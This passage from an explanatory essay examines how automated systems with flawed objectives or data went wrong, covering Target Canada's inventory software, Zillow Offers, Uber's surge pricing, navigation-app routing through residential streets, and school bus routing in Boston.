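This is specification gaming by people, much like drivers logging off together to trigger higher fares. The software worked as designed, but the score managers had set for the analysts was a faulty objective. Two people involved in the discovery acknowledged that analysts may sometimes have switched the function off by mistake, since the software was new and few people understood it. Mark Schindele, who had replaced Fisher, ordered the function fully back on, and the company saw for the first time how few products were actually in stock. It then built a tool that recorded when anyone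 switched the function off, and took that control away from analysts for some products.

The bad data and excessive forecasts probably did more than gaming to empty the shelves, because they had already jammed the supply chain by the time the first stores were open. No published figure shows how many products the analysts switched off. Gaming may have done the most harm by hiding the shortages from people who could have fixed them.

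Target also added an automatic check on new data in 2014. If someone entered a barcode with a digit missing, for example, the system refused the purchase order. Target's American system already had such checks, but the Canadian team had not had time to add one earlier. By late 2014 the stores were much better stocked.

However, too few customers returned. Brian Cornell, Target's new chief executive, visited stores in January 2015 and found full shelves but few shoppers. The company had spent $7 billion on the expansion and did not expect a profit until at least 2021, so it closed the whole chain, and about 17,600 people lost their jobs. Wahba (2015), writing in Fortune, also blames high prices, which better ordering software would not have fixed. Still, the ordering system had a reasonable objective and failed because of its data, its forecasts and a badly chosen score for employees.

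### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, also used automated buying, but its problem was that it paid too much. In 2018 it opened Zillow Offers, which bought houses for cash, renovated them and resold them. Each offer started from the Zestimate, Zillow's automated estimate of a home's current value. A pricing expert adjusted the estimate, and other models predicted how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate as an initial offer in some areas, without an expert's adjustment.

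Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. In November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter, because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices".

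A company that buys houses can lose money even if its estimates are right on average, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose 100 houses are each worth $400,000, and the company offers what its software estimates, which is $420,000 for half of them and $380,000 for the other half. If owners know what their houses are worth, only those with the higher offers accept, so the company buys 50 houses and loses $20,000 on each. Economists call this adverse selection. Real owners often accept a little less than full value for a quick sale, which is how such a business can make money.

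*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, by Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), uses an economic model to explain why companies seldom act as middlemen for homes. Homes sell slowly and are hard to value, and an owner may know about defects that the software can't detect. One of the researchers writes on a Columbia Business School page that a valuation error just above 5% can attract so many owners of problem houses that the buying company's market share collapses.

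The Zestimate may also have made its own errors harder to detect. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) describes a feedback loop in which buyers use Zillow's published estimate to decide what to pay, so sale prices move towards it. The estimate then looks more accurate than it is, because Zillow checks it against those prices. The paper finds that the algorithm was overconfident until an update in June 2021. This evidence concerns the public estimate, but Zillow Offers also used other models.

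Investors who are suing Zillow put more of the blame on managers. In 2019 Barton announced a goal of buying and selling 5,000 homes a month. According to the investors' allegations, as summarized by the US District Court for the Western District of Washington in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), Zillow was missing its buying targets in 2021 and started Project Ketchup to catch up. Managers allegedly added "overlays" to the prices that the algorithm and the pricing analysts had recommended. According to the court's 2024 order in the case, the alleged increase was up to 7%, and purchases more than doubled in a single quarter.

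In the example of the 100 houses, adding $25,000 to every offer would have much the same effect. All 100 owners would accept, so purchases would double. The company would lose $45,000 on each of 50 houses and $5,000 on each of the other 50, so its total loss would rise from $1 million to $2.5 million.

The allegations also help explain why Zillow was slow to resell the houses. To make up for the higher purchase prices, it allegedly offered contractors less money for renovations, and many of them turned the work down. Zillow therefore held unfinished houses for longer, which exposed it to any fall in prices. In its own statement, Zillow also mentioned limited renovation and resale capacity.

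The overlays were large enough to matter. Zillow hoped to sell about 7,000 houses to investment firms for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. An extra 7% on a house at that price is $28,000, close to the $31,000 write-down per home. The comparison is rough because 7% is the highest increase in the 2024 order, and many houses may have had a smaller one. Managers may also have had a good reason to raise prices, since former employees said the models had been underestimating how fast the market was rising. But Zillow also updated the Zestimate in June 2021 to respond faster to the market, so it may have corrected the same error twice.

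If the allegations are true, Zillow had the wrong objective as well as wrong forecasts. It used the number of homes bought as a proxy for building a large, profitable business, and managers could raise that number by paying more. Zillow clearly did not want the result, since it closed the business within months. But Zillow said the forecasts were the main problem, and a company with the same software but no monthly target might also have lost money.

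The investors' lawsuit may settle how much of the overpayment came from the models and how much managers added. An appeals court allowed the investors to continue suing as a group, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping* (2025). A judge has set the trial for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

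## Uber's surge pricing

Drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber decide when to work, so Uber can't schedule extra drivers for a busy evening. When requests outnumber the available cars in an area, its software raises the price there, which Uber calls surge pricing. The original version multiplied a standard fare, based on the trip's time and distance, by a number such as 1.5 or 2. Riders had to accept the higher price before the app would send their request to a driver.

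Suppose 100 people near a stadium request rides and only 60 cars are available. Each 0.5 increase in the surge multiplier leads 20 people to wait or travel some other way and attracts 5 more cars.

| Multiplier | Requests | Cars | Requests without a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 80 | 65 | 15 |
| 1.8 | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 60 | 70 | 0 |

The market clears at 1.8 times the standard fare. Eight more people get a ride than at the standard fare, but most of the shortage disappears because 32 people stop asking. The cars also go to the people who will pay most, rather than to whoever asks first. Willingness to pay thus becomes a proxy for how much someone needs a ride, though an imperfect one, since a rich person may pay more for a ride that matters less.

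### The Sydney siege and the London Bridge attack

On December 15, 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney, and people rushed to leave the area. Uber's fares there rose to four times the normal rate, with a minimum of A$100, KQED reported. Uber's Sydney branch defended the increase on Twitter as a way to bring in more drivers. It backed down within an hour, according to The Conversation's *How does Uber’s surge pricing work*. Uber then offered free rides out of the centre and, CNNMoney (2014) reported, refunds of up to A$200.

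Uber's account of events changed. The company first said it had capped prices "as soon as we became aware of the situation", in a statement reprinted by The Next Web (2014). Eight days after the siege, Curran (2014) wrote on Uber's behalf in *An Apology* that the company had not stopped surge pricing immediately and that this was "the wrong decision". The tweet supports the later account, because Uber's Sydney staff clearly knew about the siege when they defended the fares. Uber had refunded all the surge charges by the time of the apology.

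The stadium example helps explain why fares rose so far. People fleeing danger are less likely to give up on a ride, and drivers may be less willing to come. If each 0.5 increase in the surge multiplier removed only 5 requests and added only 2 cars, requests would match available cars at a multiplier of about 3.9 instead of 1.8.

Uber already had a limit for such events, but only in the United States. In July 2014 it had agreed with New York's attorney general to cap prices during "abnormal disruptions of the market" for three years. Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing* reports that the cap was the fourth-highest multiplier of the previous 60 days, and that Uber also promised a national policy. After Sydney it promised a global one. When a winter storm approached New York in January 2015, Uber capped the multiplier at 2.8, although it could reach 9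 on nights such as New Year's Eve, according to Mediaite's *NYC Brokers Deal with Uber to Cap Surge Pricing, Warns Other Companies*.

On June 3, 2017, just after 10pm, attackers drove a van into pedestrians on London Bridge and then stabbed people nearby. Surge pricing again started automatically, and one rider complained of a multiplier of 2.1, CNNMoney reported. The police posted a warning on Twitter at 10:28pm, and Uber manually turned off surge pricing near the attack at 10:50pm, according to Snopes. Uber had turned it off across central London by 11:40pm, although IBTimes UK's *'Lower than low'* quotes users who thought the company took about two hours to act. Uber made rides from the area free and refunded people who had already paid.

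Elvidge (2017), Uber's London manager, wrote in *London Bridge Attack* that the company acted "immediately" once it heard of the attack. That may well be true, but it means the limit took effect only after somebody at Uber had heard and understood the news. Snopes asked whether the company had changed its policy since Sydney and got no answer.

In both cities the software did what Uber had designed it to do. A crowd leaving a concert and a crowd fleeing a gunman produce much the same data, with many requests and few cars. The proxy fails in an emergency because someone who can't pay A$100 is in no less danger than someone who can. Balancing requests and cars was still a sensible aim, since more cars would have helped people leave. The Sydney case therefore looks more like a missing constraint than a wrong objective, and Uber's refunds suggest that the company would have wanted the constraint.

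A cap on its own spares riders the higher fare but also removes drivers' reason to come. Suppose that in an emergency 100 people request rides at the standard fare and 60 cars are available, and that each 0.5 rise in the multiplier removes 5 requests and adds 5 cars. With surge pricing, the multiplier reaches 3 and 80 people get a ride, compared with 60 at the standard fare. If Uber charged riders the standard fare but still paid drivers three times as much, 80 of the 100 people would get a ride, whether they were rich or not, and Uber would cover the difference.

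Turning surge pricing off by hand can also go wrong. In January 2017, New York taxi drivers temporarily stopped serving JFK airport to protest President Trump's travel ban. Uber turned off surge pricing there after the stoppage ended. Many people saw this as an attempt to profit from the stoppage and deleted the app, although Uber told Fortune (2017) that it had wanted to avoid profiting from the protest.

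### Evidence that surge pricing helps

The case for surge pricing is much stronger on an ordinary busy night. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, compares two nights in New York in 2015. On March 21, four times as many people as usual opened the app near Madison Square Garden after a sold-out concert. Over the next 75 minutes, the multiplier moved between 1 and 1.8. The number of drivers in the area rose to as much as double its earlier level, while requests rose much less than app openings, presumably because some people saw the price and left. Those who accepted the price could get a car, with an average wait of 2.6 minutes.

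On New Year's Day that year, a fault switched off surge pricing across the city from 1:24am to 1:50am. The multiplier in the same area fell from 2.7 to 1, and waits rose to 8 minutes. Accounts differ on how many people went without a ride. Hall and his co-authors write that most did, and Business Insider read their chart as showing that drivers fulfilled less than 20% of requests. But an abstract by Hall and colleagues on Uber's website puts the unfulfilled share at 25%. The abstract may have reversed the figures, since 25% fulfilled would roughly agree with the other two accounts.

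The outage is better evidence than the concert because it happened by chance while demand was high. It probably exaggerates the effect of permanent fixed fares, though, since people who had been waiting for the price to fall could all have requested rides at once. The concert is weaker evidence because drivers who knew when it ended might have come anyway, as the paper acknowledges, and because drivers are easier to find on an ordinary Saturday than on New Year's Eve. Two of the three researchers worked for Uber, which also supplied the data but did not pay Nosko, the third.

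*Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) gives a broader estimate, using a model of Uber's market in Houston in spring 2017. Castillo compared surge pricing with uniform prices, assuming Uber would choose the overall price level. For every $100 of fares, surge pricing made riders $3.57 better off, while drivers lost 98 cents and Uber lost 50 cents of current profit. Riders at all income levels gained, which eases the worry that surge pricing helps only the rich. Drivers who worked long hours lost the most, especially women.

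This seems to contradict Hall and his co-authors, who calculated that drivers would have earned 13% less after the concert without surge pricing. But they assumed the standard fare would stay the same. If Uber had to charge uniform prices, it would probably set them above the current quiet-hour fare, and people who drive all day work many quiet hours. UCLA Anderson Review's *Surge Pricing’s Benefits Go to a Subset of Ride-Hailing Drivers* reports a similar pattern in two Chinese cities, where part-time drivers gained most from surge pricing and full-time drivers gained least.

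Castillo's estimate that surge pricing lowered Uber's current profit suggests that the software's objective was not to make as much money as possible from each rush. In 2017 Uber may have accepted slightly lower profits because shorter waits would win it customers later.

### Drivers who log off together

Surge pricing depends on how many drivers have the app switched on, which is a proxy for how many are available. Drivers can lower that count by logging off while they are still available to work. The University of Warwick's *Uber drivers are gaming the system and even going offline en masse* describes research by Mareike Möhlmann, Lior Zalmanson and Ola Henfridsson, who interviewed drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts from a drivers' forum. "Guys stay logged off until surge," one driver wrote. Another warned that Uber would find out, and the first replied that the company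 already knew because it happened every week. Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017), in *Hands on the Wheel*, treat this as one way for drivers to regain some autonomy from the software that manages them.

In 2019 the television station WJLA found drivers doing the same at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. According to its report, *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, 120 to 150 drivers gathered in a parking lot for the evening rush. Several times a night they all switched off their apps for a minute or two, then switched them back on when the price had risen. One driver said they did this five minutes before a plane landed, and that the surge reached $10, $12 or sometimes $19 (Youn, 2019, *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*).

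An airport is a good place for this because people who have just landed late at night have fewer alternatives. Suppose 60 people want rides and 60 drivers are waiting, so there is no surge. If 20 drivers log off and riders respond as they did at the stadium, the multiplier reaches 1.4, but 16 people give up. The other 44 pay up to 61.6 standard fares in total, hardly more than the 60 that drivers would have earned without logging off. If each 0.5 rise instead drove away only 5 people, the multiplier would reach 2, and the 50 who stayed would pay up to 100 standard fares.

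Uber told ABC News that the behaviour was neither widespread nor allowed, and that it had technical safeguards against it. Lyft said it could remove drivers who did it. Zalmanson thought that only Uber could detect the pattern with near certainty, so outsiders cannot say how common it was. The airport drivers complained that Uber was keeping 35% to 40% of fares and said they could not cover their expenses.

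### Multiplying fares or adding a flat amount

A driver acting alone can also earn more from surge pricing by declining short trips. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) explains why this works and sets out the theory behind Uber's remedy. Nazerzadeh worked at both Uber and a university.

The rate for a trip depends on whether there is a surge when the trip begins, so a driver who starts a long trip just before a surge ends earns the surge rate for the whole trip. Suppose drivers normally earn 50 cents a minute, a surge has doubled this to $1, and the surge will end in a few minutes. A driver receives a request for a 10-minute trip, but could decline it, wait 5 minutes and get a 40-minute trip instead. The table shows the driver's earnings over the next 45 minutes if the company doubles normal pay, and if it adds a flat $12.50 per trip.

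| Driver's choice | Double pay | Normal pay plus $12.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the short trip, then drive at normal rates | $27.50 | $35.00 |
| Decline it and take the long trip | $40.00 | $32.50 |

Doubling adds $5 to the short trip and $20 to the long one. If both kinds of trip are equally common, a flat $12.50 costs the company the same but makes the short trip worth taking.

In Garg and Nazerzadeh's model, a payment that makes every trip worth accepting during a surge has the form

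w(τ) = mτ + z·q(τ),

where τ is the length of the trip, m is a rate per minute, z is a fixed sum and q(τ) is the probability that there will be no surge when the trip ends. If surges last 15 minutes on average and the gaps between them last an hour, q is about 45% for a 10-minute trip, 65% for 20 minutes and almost 80% for an hour. It levels off as trips get longer, so z·q(τ) is close to a flat amount for all but short trips.

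The paper tests the idea on 503,383 trips from 2017 by drivers for RideAustin, a non-profit service in Texas that used a fare multiplier. For each trip, it compares the driver's earnings over the next 90 minutes with those of another driver who was free nearby at the time. Even when the multiplier was high, drivers who accepted short trips would often have earned more by declining them. Adding a flat amount instead would have raised the value of those trips by about $15 an hour. That estimate comes from a simulation, because RideAustin never tried flat amounts, and it assumes that drivers would have behaved as they did before.

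A multiplier works better than a flat amount when a surge lasts most of the day, because the driver's next trip will probably also pay the surge rate. In quiet periods, drivers may decline long trips to stay free for the next surge, and if surges pay far more than quiet periods, no payment rule in the model can prevent this. A flat amount also doesn't stop drivers from logging off together, as happened with the dollar surges at Reagan National.

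### Drivers' pay in Britain after 2023

Garg and Nazerzadeh assume that the company sets riders' prices and drivers' pay separately. This makes it easier to give drivers an incentive to accept trips, but it also lets the company vary its share of the fare from trip to trip. In Britain, Uber used to take a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it began replacing this with a system it calls dynamic pricing, which calculates the rider's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The calculation uses the location, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber has not disclosed.

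*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) examined how drivers fared. Binns, Stein and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for gig workers, and used data protection law to obtain Uber's records of 258 British drivers and more than 1.5 million trips.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for trips | £22.20 | £19.06 |
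| Hourly pay, not counting it | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's surplus per driver per hour on trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the years before and after the change. They are adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. The surplus, which is what Uber kept after paying the driver, rose by 38%. The earlier surplus figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, so inflation may explain part of the rise.

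Uber has said that its share remained stable, and the mean share per trip supports this. The surplus could still rise because Uber took a larger share of expensive trips. If one rider pays £10 and another pays £30, a 25% share of each fare gives Uber £10 in total. If Uber instead takes 15% of the £10 fare and 35% of the £30 fare, its mean share is still 25%, but it keeps £12. On some real trips Uber took more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the rider had paid.

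Hourly pay fell mostly because drivers spent more of their time waiting. Pay per busy hour fell by only 3%, but pay per working hour, including waiting, fell by 14%, which implies that drivers were busy about 53% of the time, down from 60%. Of the 114 drivers with complete records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

The study cannot show that dynamic pricing caused all of this, as Binns and his co-authors acknowledge. Drivers told them that many new drivers had joined, which would lengthen waits under any pricing system. The 258 drivers volunteered through a campaign group, so they may have had more grievances than most. The researchers also counted the full fare even when Uber gave the rider a discount, which overstates what Uber kept on those trips.

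Uber did not address these points in its reply. It told the BBC that it did "not recognise the figures" (*Uber fares up despite driver income decline*), and TaxiPoint quoted it as saying that British drivers had earned more than £1 billion in the first three months of 2025. That averages about £10,000 for each of roughly 100,000 drivers, but the figure does not show how many hours they worked or what share Uber kept.

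A shortage of cars cannot explain all of the variation in prices now. Consumer Reports (2026) checked Uber and Lyft prices for the same trips at almost the same time, often within the same minute. Across the routes, the median difference between the lowest and highest groups of prices was about 50%. Under the old multiplier, everyone requesting the same ride at the same moment should have seen roughly the same price.

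The British study gives little reason to think that Uber's objective was wrong from Uber's point of view, because the company almost certainly chose to let its share of fares vary. Uber apologized and paid to undo what its software had done in Sydney, but in Britain it removed riders' fares from drivers' weekly reports and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. Since December 2024 it has shown drivers a weekly average of its share, but not its share of each fare. Its chief executive told investors in early 2024 that the focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

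It is less clear whether Uber also wanted lower hourly pay. But Uber still pays drivers only from the moment they accept a trip, even though the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling in 2021 that time spent logged in and waiting counts as work. An extra waiting driver therefore costs the company almost nothing and gets passengers a car sooner, but makes other drivers wait longer for their next fare.

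## Navigation apps and residential streets

Navigation apps such as Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps mainly try to minimize each user's own travel time. They estimate how long the possible routes would take and recommend the fastest. Some can also account for tolls or fuel, but the apps still plan one trip at a time and mostly ignore the delay each driver causes others. This usually suits the user, but it can work badly for other drivers and for people who live on a street that has become a shortcut.

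### Individual and system-wide routing

In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou described how drivers who each choose the fastest route can slow one another down. Suppose two roads lead from a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow one takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it is never slower than the wide road. Every driver therefore picks the narrow road, and everyone takes an hour. If half used the wide road instead, they would still take an hour, but the other half would take 30 minutes, and the average would fall to 45 minutes.

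If a share x of drivers takes the narrow road, the average trip takes (1 − x) + x² hours, which is lowest when x is one half. Drivers who join the narrow road consider the x hours they will spend on it, but not the delay they cause, an externality that also adds up to x hours across everyone else there. A toll worth half an hour of a driver's time would produce the even split. An app could also produce it by sending half its users to the wide road, but those users would have good reason to switch to a rival app that showed them the narrow one.

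Telling drivers about more roads can slow all of them down. *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022), a dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, gives an example with 100 drivers and two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 2 hours and a narrow road that takes 1 hour plus a hundredth of an hour for every car on it. A 15-minute link lets drivers use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones.

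| What drivers know without an app | Trip without apps | Trip if everyone uses an app |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two routes without the link | 3.5 hours | 3.75 hours |
| Only the route over the link | 4.25 hours | 3.75 hours |

With apps, half the drivers take the link in either case. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no driver can save time by changing route alone. Whether the apps helped or did harm depends entirely on what drivers would have done without them.

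### What travel time leaves out

An app that found the fastest routes for drivers as a group would still ignore noise, exhaust, the risk of hitting a pedestrian, and how much traffic a street was meant to have. According to Cabannes, American engineers design local urban streets for fewer than 700 vehicles a day on average. Five cars a minute would barely slow traffic on such a street, so an app would keep recommending it, even though that flow adds up to 900 cars over a three-hour rush.

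Cabannes analysed 69 newspaper articles about the side effects of app routing and found that 39 discussed safety, 23 congestion, and 16 noise and quality of life. In *Traffic jam by GPS* (2024), Schade, Savino and colleagues found similar complaints in 90 articles. These counts show what bothers residents, but they don't measure how often apps cause those problems.

Sometimes the omitted cost falls on the app's own users. In early 2018, residents of Echo Park in Los Angeles reported heavy traffic on Baxter Street, where the gradient reaches 32%. Apps were sending drivers over it to avoid a nearby bottleneck. Drivers who didn't know the street could not easily see oncoming cars, and many vehicles spun into gardens. Few drivers would knowingly accept that risk to save a few minutes, so the objective was wrong even for the apps' users. The city made two blocks one-way that May.

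### Fremont and Leonia

In most of the reported cases, the driver saved time. Fremont, California, lies on Interstate 680 between the offices of Silicon Valley and the towns where many of their workers live. ABC7 News' *Bay Area transportation experts say apps may make traffic worse* reported that, when a television crew visited, Google Maps was offering a route off the freeway that cut a 32-minute drive to 28 minutes, and Waze was sending drivers past a high school at about the time classes ended. "Literally we were hostages in our own homes," one resident told NBC Bay Area.

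According to vehicle location data in a study that Cabannes cites, 10% of the traffic that would normally have used the freeway in the afternoon rush hours of 2019 took one of two Fremont roads instead. Apps and regional growth both contributed. Between 2014 and 2018, Silicon Valley gained 152,000 jobs but only 28,000 homes, and 86,000 of the new workers lived north or east of Fremont. The city says in *Taming Traffic in Fremont* that the apps "intensified" a regional problem.

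Leonia, New Jersey, has about 9,200 residents and is near the George Washington Bridge into New York. Its mayor said that traffic on Fort Lee Road rose from 4,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day between 2014 and 2017, although engineers design that type of road for at most 6,300. On January 22, 2018, the borough closed 60 streets to outsiders during rush hours. WABC's *New Jersey town begins issuing $200 tickets to non-local drivers* (2018) reported that police started issuing the tickets on February 5 and that officials said congestion had eased immediately.

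Local businesses complained that they were losing customers because of the ban, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018), so the borough planned friendlier signs. A woman from a nearby town went to court over her right to use public roads, and that August the state's Superior Court struck down the restrictions.

Leonia's evidence against the apps is weaker than Fremont's. The mayor's figures don't show which drivers were using an app, and people had cut through the town for decades. Cabannes mentions a pedestrian killed by a bus on Fort Lee Road, but that was in 2014, before most of the reported increase.

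### Simulations and traffic counts

Alexandre Bayen's research group at Berkeley simulated the effects of growing app use in *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016). In the simulation, app users take the fastest route, while other drivers know little about small roads and mostly stay on large ones. As the share of app users rises, average travel time and total mileage fall, but traffic on small roads increases.

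In Los Angeles, app routing could triple traffic on small roads, adding 0.34 million vehicle-miles an hour, while reducing traffic on large roads by only 10%, according to a passage from the group's work in Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018). These figures imply that small roads had carried about 0.17 million vehicle-miles an hour. Since total mileage fell, large roads must have lost more than 0.34 million. They had therefore carried at least 3.4 million, or 20 times as much as small roads, so diverting a small share of their traffic is enough to overwhelm nearby streets.

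A small share of drivers using apps may be enough to fill the shortcuts until they no longer save time. In *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management*, Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues (2017) modelled Interstate 210 in Pasadena, near Los Angeles, and two parallel roads. Travel times on all three became equal once about 17% of drivers used an app. Cabannes gets 18% in a similar model, but that model puts 20,000 cars an hour on three roads that have room for 10,000. With lighter traffic, fewer drivers would need to leave the freeway before the shortcuts stopped saving time.

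A more detailed Berkeley simulation of the same freeway tracked individual vehicles and updated the app's travel times every minute. It varied the share of app users among drivers making one particular trip. When that share rose above about 30%, the recommendations became less reliable, because the app estimated travel times from current traffic and then sent so many cars to the fastest road that traffic there slowed down. The windmill planner went wrong through a similar feedback loop, because its windmills changed the wind.

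Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) found almost the opposite effect on small roads. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, they simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using real route recommendations from Google Maps, TomTom and other services. As more drivers followed the recommendations, traffic moved onto highways and main roads. These make up about 6% of the road network, but their share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 18% to 36% in Florence, from 10% to 26% in Milan and from 26% to 34% in Rome.

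The two groups make different assumptions about drivers without apps. In the Berkeley models, these drivers mostly stay on main roads, so an app can only move them off those roads. In the Italian model, they already take routes close to the fastest, including back streets, and the app often moves them to a larger road. The Italian team also requested routes for typical traffic rather than live conditions, which excludes detours around an accident. Both results could be right for different cities, or for different days in the same city.

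Traffic counts near Interstate 210 fit the Berkeley picture better. Cabannes reports that between 2013 and 2017, rush-hour traffic grew by half at one exit that apps often recommended and tripled at another. From 2014 to 2015, rush-hour trips on four alternative routes along smaller roads became about 20% slower, or roughly five minutes longer, but the freeway trip still took about 15 minutes. Either new drivers replaced those who had left the freeway, or too few had left to make a difference.

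But a detector at an exit counts cars without recording where they go, so local growth may explain part of the increase. Phone location data could show how much traffic the apps divert. The app companies have that data, but Cabannes knew of no traffic control centre or city engineer in the United States or Europe with access to it.

### Turn bans, slower streets and false reports

When Fremont's principal transportation engineer, Noe Veloso, contacted the app companies, they replied that they try to prevent congestion by spreading traffic over all public streets (*Waze and other traffic dodging apps prompt cities to game the algorithms*, 2017). Some evidence for this comes from a Google simulation of Salt Lake City, cited by Cornacchia and colleagues, in which the company's routing cut travel times by 6.5% and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7%. Cut-through traffic is also older than the apps,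 as a spokesman for Los Angeles's transport department told WGBH (*The Road Less Traveled*, 2016). Pleasanton, near Fremont, was already lowering speed limits and closing roads to stop it in the early 2000s.

Cities had also left these streets free and open to everyone. The apps treat road rules as constraints, so a city that wants to keep drivers out can make a rule. Brasuell (2017) reports in *Cities Seeking New Weapons in the Battle Against Waze-Induced Traffic* that Waze refused when Los Altos Hills, California, asked it to remove three roads from its map, but complied when the town put up signs banning through traffic.

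Fremont banned turns into its most popular shortcuts at commuting times. KALW (2017) reported that Waze added one new restriction quickly, but Google Maps took more than three months, even though Google owns Waze. After another ban, on a left turn, the apps sent drivers straight on into a different neighbourhood, Veloso told ABC7 News in *City of Fremont says traffic apps cluttering side streets*. Closing the fastest shortcut makes the second-fastest the best route, so a city may have to restrict a whole area at once.

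A city can also make its streets slower. Kelcie Ralph, a planning researcher at Rutgers University, recommended this for Leonia in *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018), because apps would stop suggesting a street that took too long. On Laurel Creek Drive in Pleasanton, drivers cutting through made up 84% of traffic in 2016. Measures to slow traffic reduced their number by 60%, which would still leave about two of them for every local driver. The city eventually banned turns onto the road from one direction.

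Slowing residential streets also delays the people who live on them. Cabannes illustrates this with a simple model of Fremont in which 20 commuters choose between the freeway and a local road that one resident must use. With no restrictions, 4 commuters cut through and the resident's trip takes 12 minutes. If the city weighs its residents' time against the traffic on their streets, its best choice is to slow the road by 5 minutes. Three commuters would still cut through, and the resident's trip would take 15 minutes. If the city could keep out only the commuters, the resident's trip would take 4 minutes.

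A toll for outsiders could do that, but American cities often lack the power to charge one. In 2019 California's legislature passed a bill to let San Francisco charge visitors $5 or $10 to drive down Lombard Street, a crowded tourist attraction. The governor vetoed it because he thought the road should be open to people whether or not they could pay. The veto and the ruling against Leonia weaken the argument that cities could simply have charged for their streets or restricted access to them. In 2021 France chose to regulate the apps directly.

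Some residents fed the apps false data. They reported crashes that had not happened, or walked slowly along the street with the app running so that their phones would look like cars in a traffic jam. Like Uber's drivers when they logged off together, they could not change the software's objective, so they changed its data. Waze began to fight false reports, and a fake jam probably doesn't last long once real cars pass through at normal speed. *New traffic apps may be pushing cars into residential areas* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) described the problem early on in Sherman Oaks, a hilly part of Los Angeles where residents put up their own no-turn signs.

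The app companies could instead add a penalty for small roads to the objective. In Fremont, a five-minute penalty on side streets would have cancelled a four-minute shortcut without slowing residents down. Google has already tested a similar change for congested roads. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten American cities, in which Google Maps switched between its normal routing and a modified version from day to day. The modified version penalized about 100 congested stretches of road in each city and sent drivers to similar roads that took about as long.

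The change affected fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen stretches and by about 0.35% across all the roads that gained or lost traffic. The measured gain is small, but because Google compared whole days in real cities, it is much better evidence than a simulation would be that individual routing wastes some of everyone's time. Bayen, who worked on the study, said the changes were deliberately minor because a large improvement would encourage people to drive more, according to an SFGATE report in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026).

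The published results cover speed, travel time and fuel, but not noise or safety on the streets that received the extra cars. Google would not tell SFGATE whether it had informed the cities or the drivers.

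## School bus routing in Boston and Louisville

School districts don't run buses for profit, and they can choose what their routing software optimizes. If they choose badly, much of the harm falls on the families they serve. Boston in 2017 and Louisville, Kentucky, in 2023 both used software to plan routes and school hours that needed fewer buses. Boston withdrew its new school hours before they took effect, and Louisville's buses ran hours late on the first day of school.

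Routes and school hours depend on each other because a bus can serve several schools in one morning if they start at different times. If 300 busloads of students must all arrive at 8:00, the district needs 300 buses. With three start times an hour apart, 100 buses may be enough.

### Boston's start-time plan

Boston Public Schools held a national competition for a better way to construct routes, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin describe their method in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (2019). The software first assigns students to stops. It then joins the stops into several sets of routes for each school, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides. Finally, it chooses one set for each school, considering all the schools together so that a bus finishing at one can go on to another. The method cut the fleet by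 7% when it was used in the summer of 2017, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. That was about 50 buses, which the researchers valued at $5 million a year.

Choosing the start times as well is much harder. With 100 schools and three possible times, there are 3¹⁰⁰ timetables, far too many to work out bus routes for each. The researchers therefore used an approximate cost, which in simplified form is

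Σ aₛ(tₛ) + Σ bₛᵤ(tₛ, tᵤ).

Here tₛ is the start time of school s, and aₛ measures how undesirable that time is for the school. For example, aₛ is high if teenagers, who need to sleep later, have to start at 7:30. The second sum covers every pair of schools s and u, and bₛᵤ is low if the same buses can easily serve both. The software changes a few schools' times, keeps the change if the total falls, and repeats. The district decided how much weight to give buses, teenagers' sleep and fairness across neighbourhoods.

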